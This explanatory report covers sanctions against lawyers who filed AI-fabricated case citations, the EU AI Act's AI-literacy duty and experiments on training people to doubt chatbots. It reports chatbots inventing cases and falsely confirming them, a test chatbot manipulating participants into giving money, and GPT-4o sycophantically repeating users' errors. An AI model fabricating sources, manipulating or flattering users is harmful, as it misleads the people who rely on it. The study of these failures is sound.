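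A colleague signed the brief because the lawyer who wrote it was not admitted to that federal court. The colleague read it for style and didn't look up any of the cases it cited. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of them. The firm didn't withdraw the brief, and when Judge Castel ordered copies of the decisions, the firm filed ChatGPT's excerpts. Castel called the legal analysis in the *Varghese* excerpt "gibberish". The excerpt starts with a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, which turns into a complaint by Anish Varghese that an airline had refused to let him board an overbooked flight.

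Castel sanctioned the lawyers for bad faith, not simply for misunderstanding ChatGPT. He had to find bad faith because he had raised the question of sanctions himself, and he wrote that sloppy research alone would not have been enough. He found it because the first lawyer had ignored strong signs that the cases were fake and made misleading statements about his research, while the second had signed without making any inquiry and had lied about being on holiday to get more time. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly and made them write to Mata and to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. He didn't order training in AI because the firm had already arranged some.

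Castel wrote that the record would look "quite different" if the lawyers had admitted the problem when Avianca raised it. Another federal judge, Choe-Groves (2026), declined to sanction a lawyer who had filed AI-drafted arguments without proper review but who understood how serious this was. She contrasted him with the *Mata* lawyer, who had kept silent.

### How a chatbot makes up a case

An LLM writes by repeatedly predicting what text comes next. ChatGPT in 2023 was not a search engine, as the blog Midwest Frontier AI points out, so it could produce a citation without looking anything up.

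Citations are easy to imitate because they have a rigid form. The one for *Varghese* was "925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)", which means volume 925 of the third series of the Federal Reporter, page 1339, in a 2019 decision of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. Volume 925 does contain 2019 decisions, and two of the three judges named in the fake opinion sat on the Eleventh Circuit, but the citation leads to an unrelated case from a different court.

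A model can often reproduce a famous citation because it appears many times in the training data. On an obscure point, the model may have little to draw on except the usual citation format and fragments of real citations. The fake *Varghese* opinion cites *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* in volume 516 of the Federal Reporter. The Supreme Court decided a case with that name, but it is in volume 516 of a different series. The opinion also cites a bankruptcy case with the real name and volume number but the wrong series. These matches suggest that the model was combining pieces it had retained.

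The lawyer made an invented citation more likely by asking ChatGPT for cases supporting one side. Such a request is usually followed by a list of cases, even when no such cases exist. Asking ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real did not verify the case, because the model produced that answer the same way it produced the citation.

Many newer tools search a legal database first and give the results to the LLM. This makes an invented case less likely, but the LLM can still misdescribe a real one. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which these tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. Fake cases can also enter the databases. Castel attached the *Varghese* text to his order so that people could see it, and UNC Law Library found that both Westlaw and Lexis initially added the full text and linked the citations in it.

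### A lawyer who taught others about AI

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the Delaware Court of Chancery's opinion of 13 November 2026 in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees. According to the opinion, the lawyer who signed the plaintiffs' brief chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, had completed several courses on AI ethics and led training for colleagues. He was running a trial of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool that the firm had not approved for general use, and used it to help draft and condense his arguments. Despite his experience with AI, he gave the citation checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without checking the cases himself.

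The judge, Lori Will, described what happened next in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026), an order of 1 July. The plaintiffs filed the brief on 22 January. Five days later the defendants pointed out fictitious citations, made-up quotations and false statements of law in it. The next day the lawyer admitted that nobody had verified the AI's citations, blamed an oversight in the paralegal's review, and filed a corrected brief.

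The correction removed the quotation marks from the false quotations but left the false statements of law. For example, the brief still cited a real case, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, for the principle that fiduciaries (people with a legal duty to act for a company) almost always have financial interests aligned with the company's. *Perconti* is about using company money for personal benefit and doesn't contain that principle. When the defendants objected again, the lawyer replied that the cases did support his arguments and that the defendants should have discussed the errors with him before telling the court. Will answered that false citations leave nothing to negotiate. She added that a lawyer can't delegate the duty to check to a paralegal, "much less" to an AI program.

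In November the judge ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 himself. The court's rules normally make a firm share responsibility, but she exempted his because of its safeguards. The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its AI ethics training before he filed the brief. Brinsa reports that the court also thought sending the lawyer on another course would be redundant.

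A lack of general knowledge about AI can't explain the original error, and it explains the correction even less, because by then his opponents had told him what was wrong. He may have been in a hurry, reluctant to admit how much was false, or convinced that his legal argument was right regardless of the cases. His clients lost nothing in that ruling, because Will decided the fee dispute in their favour on 2 February.

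### The wrong idea of a specialised tool

In August 2026, lawyers for a homeowner suing State Farm over repairs after a fire told a Los Angeles court that the insurer's motions cited cases that didn't exist. The homeowner had lost her house to foreclosure. According to CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit*, the lawyer who prepared the motions confirmed seven invented citations across eight filings, and some wrong case names and false quotations.

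She had used Irys, an AI tool for legal work. She wrongly thought it was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and that its citations had already been through an internal check. The lead lawyer on the case told the court he hadn't known anyone was using AI.

Her mistake is easier to understand than the one in *Mata*, because some legal AI tools do search real decisions and check citations. *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the current documentation for Irys describes a search function that uses CourtListener, a free database of court decisions, and a separate function for checking citations. Brinsa cautions that the documentation doesn't establish which features she had or used. But when checking is a separate step, a user can skip it and still get a brief that looks finished.

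A general warning that chatbots invent cases might not have helped her, and could even have led her to choose a specialised tool and trust it. She needed to know what this particular product did. She could have learned that from a course, or from the product itself if it had marked every citation as checked or unchecked.

### Three faults that often occur together

A fourth case shows how vague a lawyer's knowledge of AI can be. Klemchuk's *Sanctions for Misuse of AI in Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes a partner with eleven years' experience who used ChatGPT for part of a brief that cited 58 cases, one of which was fake. She told the court she knew that AI could hallucinate but didn't understand that it could make up case law. Other partners reviewed her work, as she knew they would. The lead lawyer said he didn't see checking the cases as part of his final review.

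| Case | Wrong idea of the tool | Knowledge not acted on | Checking left to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata* | Thought it was a search engine | Couldn't find *Varghese* but cited it | Signing lawyer trusted his colleague |
| *Leiske* | None reported | Had taken and led AI training | Junior lawyer and paralegal |
| State Farm | Thought it used Westlaw and checked citations | None reported | The tool itself |
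| Brief with 58 cases | Didn't know it could invent cases | Had published on the dangers of AI | Other partners |

Training can most directly correct a wrong idea of the tool, but only if it covers specific failure modes. The partner apparently knew the word "hallucination" but did not connect it to the citations in front of her. However, lawyers have a reason to exaggerate their ignorance, because ignorance sounds better to a judge than carelessness. Judge Castel rejected the *Mata* lawyer's claim that until May 2023 he could not imagine ChatGPT inventing several cases.

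Some lawyers know that AI can be wrong and misuse it anyway, sometimes even after a court has caught them. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York trademark case, the other side found 13 fake citations and eight real cases with false quotations. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* reports that the lawyer kept using flawed research methods and failing to check citations. In a case covered by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a lawyer who had already paid a $2,500 penalty for an earlier violation asked the judge for whatever was reasonable "to stop me from this nonsense". According to Brinsa, a federal prosecutor whose filing contained made-up quotations told the court that he had filed a draft by mistake and didn't mention AI. Investigators found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour.

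When lawyers leave the checking to others, the problem is as much how the work is organised as what they know. A second reader helps little if each person assumes the other has looked up the cases. The partner's firm, which had roughly 440 lawyers, had once required approval from its leadership and IT department before anyone used AI in a brief. By the time of her brief, Klemchuk notes, it required only that the lawyer using AI "meticulously review" the output.

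Lawyers also have commercial reasons to use these tools. The law firm Steptoe notes that companies' legal departments expect outside lawyers to keep up with AI, and that a British taskforce has warned that lawyers who refuse to use it could be held liable. But reading every cited case uses up some of the time the tools save.

### Fewer cases in Charlotin's database

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, began collecting court decisions about hallucinated material in April 2025. By late November 2026 his database contained 2,334 cases, as Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The count for the fourth quarter was 117 by 23 November.

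Charlotin gives most of the credit to better AI models and tools, and considers the problem modest. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert. *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) mentions that he also offers a citation checker with paid plans. He might therefore gain from making the problem sound worse, which makes his opinion more credible.

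The growing use of AI also supports his view. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If more lawyers use AI and courts still find fewer fake citations, the number of fake citations per use is probably falling. The cause could be better models, more checking or fear of sanctions, and quarterly totals aren't enough to separate them.

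The most recent figures are also incomplete. Excluding the 117 from the fourth quarter, the database has 2,217 cases from before October, but on 10 October it listed only 2,184 in total, according to the legal software company Vaquill (2026). Charlotin must therefore have added at least 33 of these cases after that date. That is more than half the drop between the second and third quarters, although some of the 33 may date from earlier quarters. Decisions can also come long after the filing. The sanction for the *Leiske* brief, which dates from January, came in November.

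The true number of fake citations is certainly higher than the total in Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. The database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, along with a few less certain ones, and Charlotin says the universe of fake citations is "necessarily wider". A fake citation is included only if someone notices it, a judge discusses it, and Charlotin finds the decision. Coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easier to get, and 1,492 of the 2,184 cases in October were American.

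Most of the cases involve people representing themselves. Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800, or about a third. Training inside law firms would not reach people who represent themselves, who often use AI because they can't get a lawyer.

Early publicity didn't stop the problem. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, the software developer Willison (2025) recalls expecting the *Mata* story to "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake, and calls that expectation naive. But AI use grew quickly over the same period, so there might have been even more cases without the publicity.

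### Errors that a citation search can't find

Anyone can detect an invented case by searching for it. Hicks, writing for the non-profit that runs CourtListener, explains that the site's free lookup tool shows whether a citation leads to a real case. Software developers can check every citation in a brief at once against a collection of more than 18 million citations. Such a check would probably have exposed the seven fakes in the State Farm motions before anyone filed them.

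A lookup tool would not have been enough in *Leiske*, because it can confirm that *Perconti* exists but not that the case supports the argument. Someone has to read the case to check that. Real cases can also be out of date. Commercial services flag decisions that later courts have overturned, but lawyers have to pay for them.

Models also make errors that don't involve citations. Hicks describes tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client didn't need to give up, or dropped good arguments from earlier filings. Only a lawyer who knows the case is likely to notice these errors, and the opposing side has no reason to point them out. They could therefore become more common without adding any cases to Charlotin's database.

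Reading cases takes much longer than confirming that they exist. Suppose a brief cites 40 cases, and each takes one minute to confirm and 20 minutes to read. Confirming them all takes 40 minutes, while reading them all takes more than 13 hours. A lawyer under pressure is likely to confirm that the cases exist but skip the reading, particularly if the tool has been right every time so far.

As models improve, checking citations can feel less worthwhile even when it is still necessary. If a tool gets one citation in 100 wrong, and the errors are independent, a brief with 58 citations still has about a 44% chance of containing at least one error.

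### Evidence for and against training

*Mata* is the best evidence for training. The lawyer testified he would never have submitted the cases if he had known that ChatGPT could make them up, and he could have learned this from one sentence. But even though he misunderstood the tool, he knew he couldn't find *Varghese*. He had been practising law for decades, and the habit of never citing a case he hadn't read would have protected him even if he knew nothing about AI.

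The State Farm motions and the brief with 58 cases also suggest that better instruction could have helped, if it had covered what a particular tool does and which errors it makes. *Leiske* is evidence against relying on courses alone, because the lawyer had more AI training than most lawyers and still didn't open the cases.

One trained lawyer's failure doesn't show that the training was useless. The firm had trained more than 200 people, and nobody knows how many errors the training helped them catch. Court records have the same bias, because a lawyer who learns to check citations and removes a fake one before filing doesn't appear in Charlotin's database.

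One judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course on AI in legal practice, writing that ignorance of the risks "is no longer an excuse" (AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026). A course suits lawyers who don't understand the tool. If lawyers understand it but don't check its output, their firm could require whoever signs the filing to confirm that they have read every cited case, and use software that blocks the filing until every citation has a match.

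The *Leiske* decision gives firms a new reason to run training courses, because a written policy and a record of attendance helped the firm in that case avoid a penalty. This could improve training, but firms could get much of the same protection from a course that doesn't change how their lawyers check briefs.

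## The European Union's duty to teach AI literacy

The law firm in *Leiske* trained its staff in AI under its own policy. In the European Union (EU), Article 4 of the AI Act, the bloc's main law on AI, has required organisations to teach their staff about AI since 2 February 2025. Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a think-tank brief, calls the EU the first jurisdiction with a binding duty of this kind across the whole economy. In November 2025, the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed lifting the duty from companies. Lawmakers instead kept a weaker version, which took effect in July 2026.

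### Who has to learn, and what

Article 4 applies to *providers*, which develop and supply AI systems, and to *deployers*, which use AI systems in their work. The company behind a chatbot is a provider. A hospital that buys a sepsis alarm and a law firm whose staff use ChatGPT are deployers. Providers and deployers must both attend to the AI literacy of their staff and of anyone else who operates AI on their behalf, such as a contractor. The duty covers harmless tools as well as risky ones, and it applies to organisations outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems.

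The Act defines *AI literacy* as the "skills, knowledge and understanding" that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. But the definition is so broad that a company could teach the risks of AI in general without explaining how its own tools fail.

The definition also covers "affected persons", such as job applicants whose CVs a program scores. Under Article 4, employers should consider these people when planning staff training, but nobody has to teach the applicants themselves.

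### What the Commission accepts

The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers from May 2025, explains how to comply. Staff should have a general understanding of AI and know which systems their organisation uses. The organisation should consider whether it builds AI or only uses it, and what its staff need to know about the risks of each system. It should then adapt the teaching to what staff already know and to the setting where they use the tool.

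An organisation doesn't need a certificate, a test or an AI officer, and it can keep its own record of what it taught. But telling staff to read the instructions is often not enough. The Commission says, for example, that employees who use ChatGPT to write advertisements or translate text should learn about specific risks such as hallucination. The lawyer in *Mata* did not know about this risk.

The Commission is less strict with specialists. It would normally count people with a degree or experience in AI development as AI-literate, though their employer should still ask whether they know the risks of the system in question. The check is worthwhile because an AI degree doesn't guarantee that someone has learned to trace failures.

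The European Commission has published more than 40 examples of training from companies and public bodies, which other organisations can follow. It has not evaluated the examples, and copying one does not guarantee compliance.

All this guidance was for the original, stricter wording of Article 4, so an organisation that follows the guidance will very probably satisfy the current wording too.

### A small firm with a hiring tool

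Suppose a heating company with 30 employees buys a program that scores CVs and selects the 20 highest-scoring applicants for interview. The office manager runs the program, and two team leaders do the interviews. The company is a deployer, so it has to support the AI literacy of all three, and of any outside recruiter who uses the program on its behalf.

The company starts by listing the AI it uses. It finds that the office manager also writes job advertisements with a chatbot, a use that needs a separate, shorter lesson. For the hiring program, the law firm Crowell & Moring explains that staff must understand how to use such a tool, its risks (such as bias), and how to reduce them.

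A general talk about bias might not help much, because the team leaders can't see the most important kind of error. If 200 people apply, the team leaders meet 20 and learn nothing about the other 180. Suppose the program marks people down for gaps in employment and has wrongly rejected 18 good candidates. The interviews could still go well, and everyone would conclude that the program works. If the office manager reads 20 of the rejected CVs, chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one of the 18 is about 89%. A useful lesson would explain why someone has to read rejected CVs, and set aside time for the manager to read them.

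The company would then record who attended, what they learned and why it chose that lesson. Interface recommends going further, though the law does not require it. Its proposal divides workers into three tiers and places people who oversee recruitment screening in the highest. The employer would assess these workers' competence and review it at least once a year.

The AI Act's stricter rules for high-risk systems, which include recruitment tools, will apply from 2 December 2027. Deployers will then have to make sure that trained people oversee these systems. Lawmakers postponed the rules from August 2026, a delay that Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, calls the most consequential of the recent changes. For now, Article 4 is the only part of the Act that requires the heating company to train anyone to use its hiring program.

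Under the high-risk rules, if a software company turns a general chatbot into a hiring tool, the chatbot's maker will also have to tell the company about "known limitations and failure modes". The maker can avoid this by clearly specifying that nobody should turn its chatbot into a high-risk system. Where the rule applies, it could help more than a course, since the office manager can't teach colleagues about faults the maker hasn't disclosed.

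### How the duty changed in 2026

The Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025 was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to cut companies' administrative costs. According to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*, the proposal would have replaced the requirement on organisations with encouragement from the Commission and national governments.

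The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. They adopted the final law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), on 8 July, and it took effect on 27 July.

| Version | What companies must do | What governments and the Commission must do |
|---|---|---|
| Original, from February 2025 | Take measures to ensure, as best they can, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy | Nothing under Article 4 |
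| Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Nothing binding | Encourage companies to teach AI literacy |
| In force since 27 July 2026 | Take measures to support the development of AI literacy | Support companies' efforts, and publish practical examples and recommendations |

So in December 2026, companies still have the duty, and public authorities have a new duty to help them. KI-Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), an article from a German learning platform, welcomes the outcome as a pragmatic adjustment.

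The new wording concerns effort more than results. Suppose the heating company holds its session, but the office manager still believes that a CV score measures how well someone will do the job. An inspector could have argued under the old wording that the manager's knowledge was insufficient. Now the company has complied if the session was a suitable measure, because it doesn't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of AI literacy.

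National market surveillance authorities, which police product rules, were due to begin enforcing Article 4 in early August 2026, about a week after the change. They can impose penalties under national law. The Commission's guidance suggests that a penalty is more likely if poor training led to an incident. The Act gives an injured person no right to compensation, though they may be able to sue under national law.

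### The case for and against a company duty

In the preamble to the new law, lawmakers say that strict obligations don't suit every kind of company and add to the burden on smaller ones. They also argue that AI literacy should be a priority whether or not companies face penalties. Some critics wanted the EU to cut much more from the Act. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) complains of overregulation and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real".

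The burden on small companies is real but easy to exaggerate. The heating company needed a lesson, some of the office manager's time and a written record. Uncertainty may have cost companies more than the teaching, because nobody had defined a "sufficient level" of AI literacy and nervous employers could keep buying more courses.

Inspectors would also have had no reliable way to check whether staff met the standard that lawmakers gave up. Interface cites a 2024 review of AI literacy tests, which found that the validated ones were for students and the general public. Few had gone through more than basic validity checks, and none had been tested across cultures.

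The best argument for keeping a duty on companies is that they know which tools their staff use and for what. A government course can explain that hiring software may be biased, but only the heating company can arrange for someone to read its rejected CVs. Companies may not teach staff about such problems unless they are required to. Interface observes that corporate training often focuses on productivity and how to use tools, while staff also need to understand limits and failure modes.

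The duty could still lead companies to run courses mainly for the record. Interface opposes introducing a certificate for workers for now, because companies might treat it as a formality and buy untested courses. A weak duty carries some of the same risk, since a company can show an inspector an attendance list much more easily than a change in how people work. Experiments could test whether training does change how people work, but neither side of the debate has made much use of them.

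### People outside the duty

Article 4 does not require training for people who use AI privately, because the Act excludes purely personal use. A chatbot company has to teach its employees but not its customers. This leaves out people who ask a chatbot about chest pain or use one to prepare their own court case.

The duty doesn't cover many researchers either. The Act doesn't apply to AI that people develop and use solely for scientific research, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A university team could build a crack detector for a paper without any training in how such models fail. If a road authority later used the detector on its bridges, it would have to support the AI literacy of its own inspectors, but the researchers would know most about the detector's weaknesses, such as the lack of wet concrete in their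 photographs. The exemption protects the freedom to experiment and is reasonable as long as the detector stays in the laboratory, but it means Article 4 can't make up for what researchers missed in their degrees.

Even at work, the duty applies only to organisations that provide or use AI. Interface reports figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, showing that 20% of EU companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. The share was 55% among large companies. By country, it ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. These figures don't measure how many companies train their staff, and employees may use chatbots without their employer's knowledge.

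Anyone can take a public course on AI, but far fewer people do than use chatbots. Elements of AI, a free online course from Finland that opened in 2018, has had more than two million enrolments worldwide. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users by spring 2025, or about 250 for every enrolment in the course. Other courses exist, but enrolment figures overstate how many people learn the material, because many who start a free course don't finish it.

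### Why chatbot users need no licence

Drivers have to pass a test, pilots need a licence, and only qualified professionals may prescribe restricted medicines. All of them can seriously hurt other people. A careless driver may kill a pedestrian who never agreed to the risk, whereas bad advice from a chatbot most often hurts the person who asked for it. Governments generally give adults more freedom to risk their own health and money than to risk other people's.

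Licences also need a point at which someone can enforce them. Police can stop a car, and a pharmacist can refuse a prescription. Anyone can open a chatbot on a phone in seconds, and checking every user would require identification for something many people use like a search engine.

The exam would also be difficult to write. Driving is one task and its rules change slowly, whereas a chatbot user may ask about a rash and then a tenancy agreement, which call for different knowledge. The model may also change from one month to the next, as GPT-4o did in April 2025.

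A licence would have a serious drawback too, since it would shut out people who turn to chatbots because they can't get a doctor or a lawyer. For most chatbots it would probably do more harm than good. But licensing prescribers protects patients who know nothing about pharmacology, by putting a trained person between them and the drug. A chatbot can give medical advice without such a person, so the user has to judge the advice alone.

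Without a licence, no one is clearly responsible for teaching adult consumers. Employers have legal and commercial reasons to train staff, and schools can reach children, but neither reaches a retired person at home. Developers could teach people inside the product, for instance by showing which claims have been checked, but they may fear that talking about failures will drive users away.

### Teaching AI in schools

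Schools could teach the next generation of consumers about AI before they start work. On 18 June 2026 the European Commission and the Organisation for Economic Cooperation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, presented an AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools. The Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners* describes 19 competences in four areas: engaging with AI, creating with AI, managing AI and shaping AI. It also reports that 68% of teenagers already use AI, while education systems often lack a way to teach it.

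The EU can't impose this framework, because its member states control their own schools. Education ministers agreed in November 2026 to call for AI skills at every stage of life (Council of the EU, *Equipping Europeans for the age of AI*, 2026), but each country decides the details.

The Commission also plans a certificate in AI literacy for 15-year-olds, starting in the 2027/28 school year. According to Naharnet's *EU plans 'AI literacy' certificates for schoolchildren* (2026), the Commission's vice-president Roxana Mînzatu wants pupils to learn how AI works, how to check its answers and recognise manipulation, and when to stop using it. These are sensible aims, and checking a chatbot's answer is a more useful skill than defining a neural network. However, the certificate will start before PISA 2029, the OECD's international school tests, which will assess media and AI literacy. If the Commission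 doesn't test its own exam carefully, the certificate could have the same problem that Interface warns about in certificates for workers.

China went further in May 2025, when its education ministry required schools to teach AI. Beijing alone enrolled about 1.8 million students that autumn. Britain has concentrated on adults and aims to train 10 million workers by 2030 through partnerships with companies such as Google and Microsoft.

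In the United States, a presidential order promotes AI literacy through schools, teacher training and apprenticeships, but doesn't require employers to take part. State governments are promoting it too. Oduro and Akanegbu (2026), in *(404) Job Not Found*, point out that the federal government is promoting AI literacy while ending funding meant to narrow the digital divide, the gap between people with good access to technology and those without it.

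## Experiments in teaching people what AI gets wrong

Governments and employers are paying for AI literacy courses without much evidence about what the courses change. Researchers usually evaluate this kind of teaching by asking learners how much they know about AI, as Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *Train Yourself as an LLM*. It is more useful to give trained and untrained people the same tasks, with an AI tool that is sometimes wrong, and count how often each group accepts wrong advice and rejects right advice. Few researchers have done this, and most of their experiments are small. So far, training has changed how people use chatbots more than it has improved their final decisions.

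### A few minutes of reading

The simplest form of training is a short text. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school to read one of two texts. One only introduced ChatGPT, while the other also explained how it predicts text, showed examples of hallucinations and gave tips for using it. Pupils spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the longer text. Both groups then worked on eight maths puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer, which was wrong for four of them.

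| Average per pupil | Longer text | Introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, out of four | 1.9 (49%) | 2.2 (56%) |
| Right answers rejected, out of four | 1.5 (37%) | 0.8 (19%) |
| Both errors, out of eight | 3.4 | 3.0 |

Pupils who read about ChatGPT's faults rejected more right answers, and this rise was statistically significant. They also accepted slightly fewer wrong answers, but that drop could easily be due to chance. They seem to have become more suspicious of ChatGPT without getting better at telling when it was wrong.

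The experiment probably exaggerates the harm done by suspicion. Pupils who rejected ChatGPT's answer had to choose from four others, so they couldn't work through the puzzle and come back to the answer they had doubted. The teaching also lasted only four minutes. Puppart and Aru cite earlier experiments in which a short text did reduce overreliance. In one of them, people read that an AI system did worse on unfamiliar data, which, unlike a general warning, gave them a way to tell which answers to doubt.

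In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested general warnings on many more people, with 1,223 American participants across two experiments. Most read a misleading article, written with ChatGPT, in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and high earners benefit everyone. Some first read a passage explaining that AI tools reproduce human biases and make things up.

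The passage lowered people's trust in AI-generated information in both experiments, but it didn't significantly reduce the article's influence on their views about economics. ChatGPT's own disclaimer, that it "can make mistakes", affected neither their trust nor the article's influence. A 77-word correction after the article did help. It said that much of the article's evidence was incorrect and described the main criticisms of the theory. Spearing and colleagues couldn't distinguish the views of people who got both the passage and the correction from those of people who had never read the article.

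Spearing and colleagues suggest that the warned readers knew too little economics to find the flaws in the argument. That is probably right, and it applies to most uses of a chatbot, because people tend to ask about things they don't know. But the warning may still have had a small effect. In the second experiment it reduced the article's influence by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary), though this narrowly missed statistical significance. Tech Policy Press' *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* reports that explanations given in advance make misinformation less credible by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations.

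Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed this kind of research in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*. Of the measures they examined, general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, the usual ChatGPT disclaimer made no difference to whether medical students took ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. Telling people where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising, and in another study it helped them catch errors in three kinds of task. The evidence for this is still limited, but it fits the State Farm case, where the lawyer needed to know what her own tool did and didn't check.

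### Practice with a chatbot

Practice may work better than reading. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 116 pupils at a French middle school. Seventy-six of them had attended a two-hour workshop on how LLMs work and fail, where they practised judging a chatbot's answers and improving their prompts. Two days later, all the pupils used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information.

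Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% for untrained pupils. When they did accept one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28%. They accepted good prompts almost as often as the untrained pupils did, so they hadn't become indiscriminately suspicious, which the Estonian pupils seem to have done. Their final answers scored an average of 11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3 for the untrained pupils.

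A gain of about one point is modest for pupils who behaved so differently, and the workshop may not account for all of it. The school timetable determined which classes attended, so the trained pupils may already have been better at science. Another 27 pupils went to the workshop but missed the test. Nobody knows whether the new habits lasted beyond two days.

Clerc and colleagues also asked pupils how well they understood ChatGPT and how far they trusted it. Their answers were almost uncorrelated with their performance (a correlation of 0.01), so a school that judged the workshop by these questions would have learned very little about whether it worked.

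Fan and colleagues found a similar mismatch among 274 American adults. Half spent about 15 minutes acting as an LLM in training. They predicted the next word, imitated model answers and chose the replies that would earn the highest reward. They also saw examples of how an LLM can persuade people with emotional appeals. The other half watched a video about the history of AI. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that tried to get them to donate to a charity, give money for no particular cause, or book a hotel it was promoting.

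The role-players rated their own AI literacy higher, at 55.2 out of 70 compared with 51.4, and their odds of being persuaded were 42% lower. In the control group, 32% gave money to the chatbot that had no cause. Cutting those odds by 42% would bring the figure down to about 22%, or about a third fewer people. The estimate is imprecise, since the data are consistent with a reduction in the odds of anywhere from 4% to 65%.

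The rise in literacy scores didn't explain the drop in persuasion, because people with higher scores were not significantly harder to persuade. The examples of manipulation may have mattered more, though Fan and colleagues didn't test each part of the tutorial separately. No real money was at stake, which may have made people more generous than usual.

It is also unclear whether the role-players became more discerning or just more resistant. They were also somewhat less likely to give to the charity. They rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful than the control group did, which Fan and colleagues take as an encouraging sign of discernment. But that chatbot was promoting certain hotels, often with slanted information and claims of scarcity, so the higher rating wasn't clearly warranted.

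### Training against sycophancy

A user who knows that chatbots tend to agree with people can ask for criticism instead. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) tested whether this helps in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*. In each of four tasks, 60 participants ranked options for surviving an emergency on their own, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o and then submitted a final version. The participants had little experience with chatbots, and their average age was 50.

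After the second task, everyone watched a short video about AI that mentioned sycophancy. Then 32 people learned specific ways to counter it, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt and asking for criticism and evidence. The other 28 learned general tips for writing clear prompts.

Training participants against sycophancy made GPT-4o much less likely to repeat their exact ranking mistakes, such as putting a compass second. The odds of it placing a wrong item in the same position as the participant were 74% lower than in the group that learned general tips. But GPT-4o was no less likely to include the wrong item somewhere in its recommendations, and participants' final rankings were no more accurate. GPT-4o also recommended more wrong items to participants who started with more wrong items.

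Koyuturk and colleagues suggest that an LLM may repeat whatever is already in a conversation, even if it has no tendency to please the user. If so, asking a chatbot for criticism can't fully undo the effect of showing it a bad ranking. It might work better to ask for the chatbot's own ranking first and then compare the two.

The results are preliminary. Both groups had heard about sycophancy, so the experiment compares two kinds of training and may understate how much the special training helps compared with no training. But GPT-4o followed the order of users' wrong items more closely in the specially trained group at the start, so part of the later fall could be a return to normal.

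### Doctors with 20 hours of training

Some doctors have had far more training than any of these participants. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The trial tested whether they still showed *automation bias*, the tendency to accept automated advice uncritically.

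Each doctor diagnosed six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the doctors got the original recommendations, and the other half got versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the doctors consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Doctors given the original advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. That is an average over all six cases, but the flawed advice contained errors in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores by an average of about 28 points on the cases where they appeared.

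Twenty hours of training evidently didn't fully protect these doctors from bad advice, since they still lost 14 points. They might have lost more without the training, perhaps 20 points, but the trial can't show whether it helped because there were no untrained doctors to compare them with.

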